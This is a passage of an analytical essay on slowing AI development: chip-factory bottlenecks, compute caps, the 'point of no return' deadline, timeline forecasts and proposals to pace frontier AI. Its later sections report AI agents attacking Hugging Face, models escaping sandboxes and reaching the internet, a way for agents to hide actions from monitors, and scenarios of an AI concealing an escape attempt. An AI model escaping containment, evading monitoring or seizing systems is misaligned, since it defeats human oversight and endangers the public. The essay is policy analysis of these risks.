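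Memory is another limit, because a processor that can't get data quickly enough sits idle. A few factories make much of the world's memory. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes accidents that show how fragile this supply is. In 1993 a fire at a Japanese chemical plant cut off most of the world's supply of a resin used to package chips. The price of memory rose from about $39 to $89 a megabyte within four weeks, although manufacturers soon found substitutes. In 2019 a 13-minute power cut at one factory reduced global flash memory output for that quarter by an estimated 16%.

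Some shocks last much longer. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit the centre of a region that made about a quarter of the world's hard drives. The backup company Backblaze didn't see the price per gigabyte return to its earlier low for two years, and after that the price fell more slowly than it had before the floods. But the number of manufacturers had also shrunk to three, and buyers were switching to tablets, so the floods may not explain the slowdown.

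Gwern uses these cases to argue that governments could slow Moore's law at the chip factories. When he wrote, fewer than 14 companies accounted for most of the world's chip manufacturing, and the number falls with each generation because factories become more expensive. Twenty companies could make chips with features of 130 nanometres, but only five could make them at about 20. A leading factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and by 2017 estimates for the next generation had reached $20 billion. "Moore's second law" is the claim that this cost doubles every three or four years, though these figures imply a doubling about every five.

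Advanced chip factories would be hard to hide, since they need huge sites, a lot of purified water and tens of megawatts of power. All the leading ones Gwern knew of were in countries allied with the United States. He thinks that terrorists could delay progress by a few years at most, while a coalition of states could regulate the whole industry. He originally wanted to delay brain emulation, the simulation of a scanned human brain, which might need far more computing power than other kinds of AI. The argument applies equally to today's AI, which also depends on enormous numbers of advanced chips.

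It is much less clear that states would agree to do it. A country that refused could build its own factories and gain a large commercial and military advantage. Gwern also stresses the harm to everyone else, because slower economic growth keeps people poor and poverty leads to deaths. A newer proposal in Tech Policy Press to cap the number of transistors on chips has different aims, including reducing energy use and making it easier for new companies to enter the market.

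The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but finished chips are hard to control. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion worth of them into China through Malaysia. Factories are far harder to move secretly than chips, which supports Gwern's choice to target factories.

How long such rules would delay a dangerous capability depends on what they stop. Suppose the capability needs 1,000 times today's "effective computation", which is computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training computation grows fivefold each year and efficiency threefold, the total grows 15-fold and reaches that level in about 2.6 years. If chips stopped improving but companies could still buy as many as they wanted, it would take 2.9 years, so ending Moore's law alone would add only about five months. If training computation stopped growing,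 it would take 6.3 years, and perhaps longer, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

Limiting how many chips the factories make would therefore do much more than limiting how good the chips are. It would also avoid adding to the overhang. If governments stopped large training runs but let the factories keep making chips, unused computing power would pile up, and whoever resumed training first could use it all at once.

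## How the deadline is derived, and whether it holds

Slower growth in computing power helps only if people can finish something useful before it is too late, so the closing-window argument depends on a deadline. That deadline is the point after which people can no longer change the outcome, and it could come well before anyone builds a superintelligence or an AI takes power.

### The point of no return

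Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that planners should care about the day when people working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He calls this the point of no return, and gives three examples of how it could come early:

- A developer has a superhuman AI agent in confinement, but nobody knows how to align it. Rivals will soon build their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. Actual conquest might take years, but by then nobody could prevent it.
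- Weak, specialised AIs have spread through the economy. They improve much faster than safety techniques do, and they make so much money that slowing them down is politically hopeless.
- AI is still unimpressive at everything except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that governments and developers no longer take the risk seriously.

The economic and persuasion examples could happen without a superintelligence, so anyone watching for one would miss them. They are also less final, because voters and governments sometimes change their minds, especially after an accident. The confinement example is more convincing, but it assumes that rivals are close and that nobody solves alignment in time.

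The date also depends on whose influence counts. Kokotajlo defines it for "AI risk reducers", a fairly small community, and in one version of his persuasion example that community breaks up. Governments might still be able to act after that.

He allows that people's influence could fade over several years and may already be declining. A gradual decline seems at least as likely as a sudden loss, and it would make any single date an approximation. If people's ability to change the outcome fell by a fifth each year, half of it would be gone in just over three years.

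### Working back to a starting date

With a date for the point of no return, the deadline for starting a remedy is a subtraction:

latest useful start = point of no return − lead time

If the point of no return is 2028, a remedy that needs two years has to start by 2026, and one that needs 20 years should have started by 2008. If it is 2050, those deadlines become 2048 and 2030. So two people in 2026 could agree completely about how well each remedy works and still disagree about what to do. The one who expects 2028 should start the two-year remedy at once and give up on the 20-year one, while the one who expects 2050 still has time for both. Human enhancement through embryo selection, which takes 20 years or more, is a serious option only if the later date is right.

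Laws fall somewhere in between. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act took effect about three and a half years after it was proposed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

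Nobody knows the real date, so it is more realistic to work with probabilities. Suppose the point of no return has the same chance *h* of arriving in each year. A remedy that starts now and needs *L* years then has this chance of being ready in time:

P = (1 − *h*)^*L*

| Chance per year | Years until the odds are even | Two-year remedy in time | 20-year remedy in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 81% | 12% |
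| 2.5% | 27 | 95% | 60% |

Even at 10% a year, the slow remedy would be worth the same effort as the fast one if it were nearly seven times as effective. At 2.5% a year, it would need to be only about 1.6 times as effective.

Some remedies work by delaying the deadline. A law begun at the start of 2026 that took as long as the AI Act would be ready in mid-2029, too late if the point of no return is in 2028. If developers slowed down enough to push that point back to 2030, the same law would be ready in time. This is a good argument for starting with whatever can delay the deadline soonest, even if it solves nothing by itself.

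### What the forecasts date

People take the deadline from forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones in ability. No major forecast gives a date for the point of no return itself.

Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in September 2025 that AGI could arrive by 2029. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100.

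The last two columns below show the latest useful starts if the point of no return fell exactly on each milestone.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Start of a two-year remedy | Start of a 20-year remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | 2028 | 2026 | 2008 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | 2032 | 2030 | 2012 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 | 2045 | 2027 |
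| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Same | 2050 | 2048 | 2030 |

Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. Even Metaculus's forecasts for its own two questions differ by four years. The institute's definition is far more demanding, since the AI must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every one of those occupations. A strategically superhuman agent could fail that test just because it was mediocre at architecture.

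The institute's dates also assume that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. The median panelist gave that an 80% chance, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, not 50%. But the institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

The point of no return might come before a given milestone, for the reasons in Kokotajlo's examples. It might also come years after, if the first system to match human professionals is easy to monitor and switch off. Anyone who treats the milestone's date as the deadline assumes the two possibilities cancel out.

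### Abilities that expire separately

"The ability to change the outcome" covers several different abilities, and they don't all run out together.

Researchers have been getting better at understanding AI systems. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks pausing AI in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to study for the dangers that mattered. He compares it to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. The sparrows in Bostrom's fable had the same problem when they tried to work out how to tame an owl without having one. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The chance to learn from them would end if models became good enough at hiding what they do from the people studying them.

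Restricting computing power gets harder with time. Aguirre proposes legal limits on the total computation that goes into a model, initially 10²⁷ operations, and on how fast a model can run. He thinks governments could enforce these limits through the few companies that make advanced chips, partly with security features in the chips. For example, a chip could stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence.

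He expects such limits to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve. If a dangerous system needs *m* times the permitted computation today, and that requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the limit blocks it for:

t = ln *m* / ln *r*

A system that now needs 100 times the limit would fit within it in about five years if the requirement fell 2.5-fold a year, a rate Aguirre cites for image recognition. At 60-fold a year, the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, it would take just over one year. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would affect more ordinary computing.

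When Aguirre chose his limit of 10²⁷ in March 2025, no model had used that much computation in training. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released a few months later, used about half that amount. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs would have passed the limit around the end of 2025. A government that adopted the same limit now would probably be telling companies to give up models they already have, which is much harder than telling them not to build new ones.

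Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows which country will build superintelligence first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of the United States and China each promising to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race. A country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but once it has won, it has no reason to offer the deal. The weak point is enforcement, because the winner will also be the country best able to break its promise. Forethought accepts that making such promises credible is very challenging.

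The ability to stop AI development depends partly on the people doing it. Forethought suggests that machine-learning researchers form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain red lines. The researchers would lose most of this influence once AI could do their jobs. That could happen before any AI was better than people at strategy, because strategy is harder to practise than machine-learning research.

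### What can wait for later AI

If AI will soon be much better than people at solving problems, working on most of them now may seem pointless. In the strongest version of this view, only alignment needs attention in advance, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make every other preparation irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems.

Forethought agrees about some problems. Extra effort on finding new drugs by hand may not achieve much if AI soon transforms drug discovery. Nanotechnology and technologies that reshape people's preferences will probably arrive late enough for AI to help manage them. But other preparations can't wait:

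- Some dangers come before the AI that could help with them. A group of people might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, which should be easier than an AI doing it alone. Any later superintelligence would then belong to that group.
- Early decisions can last a long time. Forethought expects major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last one went nearly 60 years effectively unchanged.
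- Some things take years however good the advice is. Elected leaders serve fixed terms, and people need time to learn enough to judge what an AI tells them.

People can also work to get AI's help sooner. American and British civil servants who handle sensitive matters can't easily use the best models available to the public, and fixing that requires changing procurement and security rules. Forethought thinks that even a few months' head start could matter enormously when AI is improving very fast.

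How much work people can leave to AI depends on the order in which its abilities arrive. They can leave a lot to it if it becomes good at designing treaties and checking alignment research well before it becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to become dangerous before it is good at checking alignment research. The evidence so far is limited, but AI's lead over champion debaters and the poor results of late-2025 models in the business simulation suggest that AI may become good at influencing decision-makers before it can give them reliable strategic advice.

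Most people who worry about a deadline want slower progress now, but Forethought suggests that faster algorithmic progress now could also gain time. It would leave fewer easy improvements for AI to find later, which would spread the fastest period of change over a longer time. This only works if the early progress doesn't itself bring the dangerous systems closer, which seems hard to arrange.

### Who wants what

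People who agree that time is short disagree about what to do. Aguirre wants governments to prevent both superintelligence and fully autonomous AGI, and to encourage AI tools that stay under human control. He proposes limits on computation, licensing and, eventually, an international agreement that would have to include China and the United States. Because regulation may come too late, he wants legislators to start by making developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. Courts could apply that rule before detailed safety standards existed.

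Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development to halt, potentially for decades. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Amodei wants to slow down without stopping. In his September essay he gives two reasons for having become more worried. AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposes three steps:

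1. Developers give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can verify them.

He thinks even an extra year or two, if developers used it for alignment research, could greatly reduce the risk.

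His timing looks awkward under the deadline rule. Six to twelve months from September 2026 is March to September 2027. For a law that took as long as the AI Act to be ready by then, work would have had to start between September 2023 and March 2024, around the time when he thinks a pause made little sense. His position is consistent, because legislators can have plenty to do even when researchers have too little to study in a laboratory, and he testified to a Senate committee about AI regulation in July 2023. A botnet is also not a point of no return. Still, the short timeline explains why he wants companies to act first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that laws take time while AI advances quickly, so companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime.

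More than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it does not ask anyone to slow down. Dean Ball, one of the signers, says in a comment quoted in the blogger thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signers he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Kokotajlo goes further with his proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lawfare describes as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence.

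Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is more specific about legislation. He calls for risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and safety thresholds developers must meet before advancing further. But he still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely.

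In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that the worry about authoritarian states seems to concern a pause that China doesn't join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or why Anthropic would notice if it couldn't be. These are fair questions, because the case for slowing down instead of stopping depends heavily on the answers.

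Amodei also has a commercial interest. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and he argues that the leading developers could coordinate their pace without losing their commercial advantage. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers dismissed Amodei's first essay as marketing. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind nevertheless supported it. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far short of an agreement on pace.

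### Deadlines that passed

Some earlier AI deadlines have already passed. Alexey Turchin (2021) admits in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* that some of the earliest predictions, for 2021 and 2022, had clearly failed. One forecast he discusses used the falling error rate of image-recognition programs to predict AGI between 2021 and 2026. The programs did pass the human level at recognising images, but no AGI had followed by the time of Turchin's update. The forecaster had extended the trend fairly well but misjudged what it would lead to, and anyone who extrapolates task time horizons today could make the same mistake.

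Turchin suggests preparing for the date by which the chance of AGI reaches 5%, because people who prepare for the median arrival date will be too late half the time. Similarly, an engineer needs to know the earliest time a bridge might collapse, not the average time. Applied to a survey of experts, this rule gave 2022, which is a date to prepare for rather than a prediction of when AGI will arrive.

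If a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening by a certain date, that date should pass without incident 19 times out of 20, so a single miss is very little evidence against the forecaster. This also makes such forecasts almost impossible to test. Even if 5% was the right probability every time, 20 independent forecasts would all pass without incident about 36% of the time. Amodei's warning about a botnet is easier to check because it is specific and runs out in September 2027. If it doesn't come true by then, people should trust his next warning less, though slower development or better defences could also be the reason.

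### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, which would give people longer to respond. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the gap between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. He expects a gap because companies have to adapt the AI to particular uses and get past regulations, and he gives a 25% chance that it is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten.

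Slow adoption would help a lot against Kokotajlo's economic scenario, in which AI becomes too profitable to restrain. It would also leave a hostile AI with fewer factories, weapons and accounts to control at the start, like a chess engine that begins without some of its pieces. It would help much less against a system that is dangerous before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any customer had adopted them. AI companies can also use new models for AI research as soon as they finish them, so the kind of progress Amodei worries about most doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt the models.

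### Hasty policy

Acting quickly can make things worse. Turchin, despite his early dates, thinks quick attempts to ban AI would probably fail and would damage long-term work on alignment. Forethought's example of space law is also a reason for caution, since a badly written treaty could last 60 years too.

In the current American argument over "preemption," some politicians want a federal AI law that would stop states from passing their own. If Congress wrote weak rules in a hurry and included a preemption clause, it could block stronger state laws for years. Amodei and thezvi both want states to remain free to pass stricter laws on the most advanced AI. Legislators can also make rules easy to revise, as Aguirre does by leaving his limits adjustable.

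Quick measures can also reassure people without doing much. Thezvi praises the commitment to evaluators inside companies but says that, in practice, the companies haven't given them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. He also thinks a company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without taking it seriously. These problems are a reason to prefer measures that people can check and undo, but not a reason to wait for perfect policy when the deadline might be close.

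### Whether an opportunity can reopen

The window may reopen after it closes. In 2023 an open letter calling for a pause in AI development did not stop the leading companies, but in 2026 two of them held back training on their own.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach its "critical" level of hacking ability. Axios reported that one kind of training stopped for two weeks.

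OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

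The fixes may not be complete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, separately found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the problems affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this.

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Michael Parekh notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law (2026, *AI*).

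The difference matters because waiting periods add up over successive models. If six generations of models remain before the point of no return, a 14-day wait for each adds 12 weeks, while a wait of 60 to 90 days adds about 12 to 18 months. Both figures are upper limits, since developers would keep working with older models while they waited. Only the longer wait comes close to Amodei's extra year or two.

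People can still halt AGI development, and a scare can make that easier. Aguirre had written that the will to halt AGI would probably come from intense advocacy or a significant disaster caused by AI. The Hugging Face attack did little economic damage but still changed how the industry talked about slowing down. This counts against the assumption that human influence can only shrink.

The pauses were long enough to repair software, but it is less clear that they allowed time for slower work, such as negotiating a treaty or setting up a new regulator. The longest lasts about six weeks, roughly 3% of the time the AI Act took. A treaty or a new regulator would need a longer delay than any company has yet accepted. The companies chose when to stop and resume, and each could worry about losing ground to rivals that kept going.

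The OpenAI pauses also followed incidents that people noticed and survived. An AI that hid its first serious attempt, or succeeded at it, would give no such warning.
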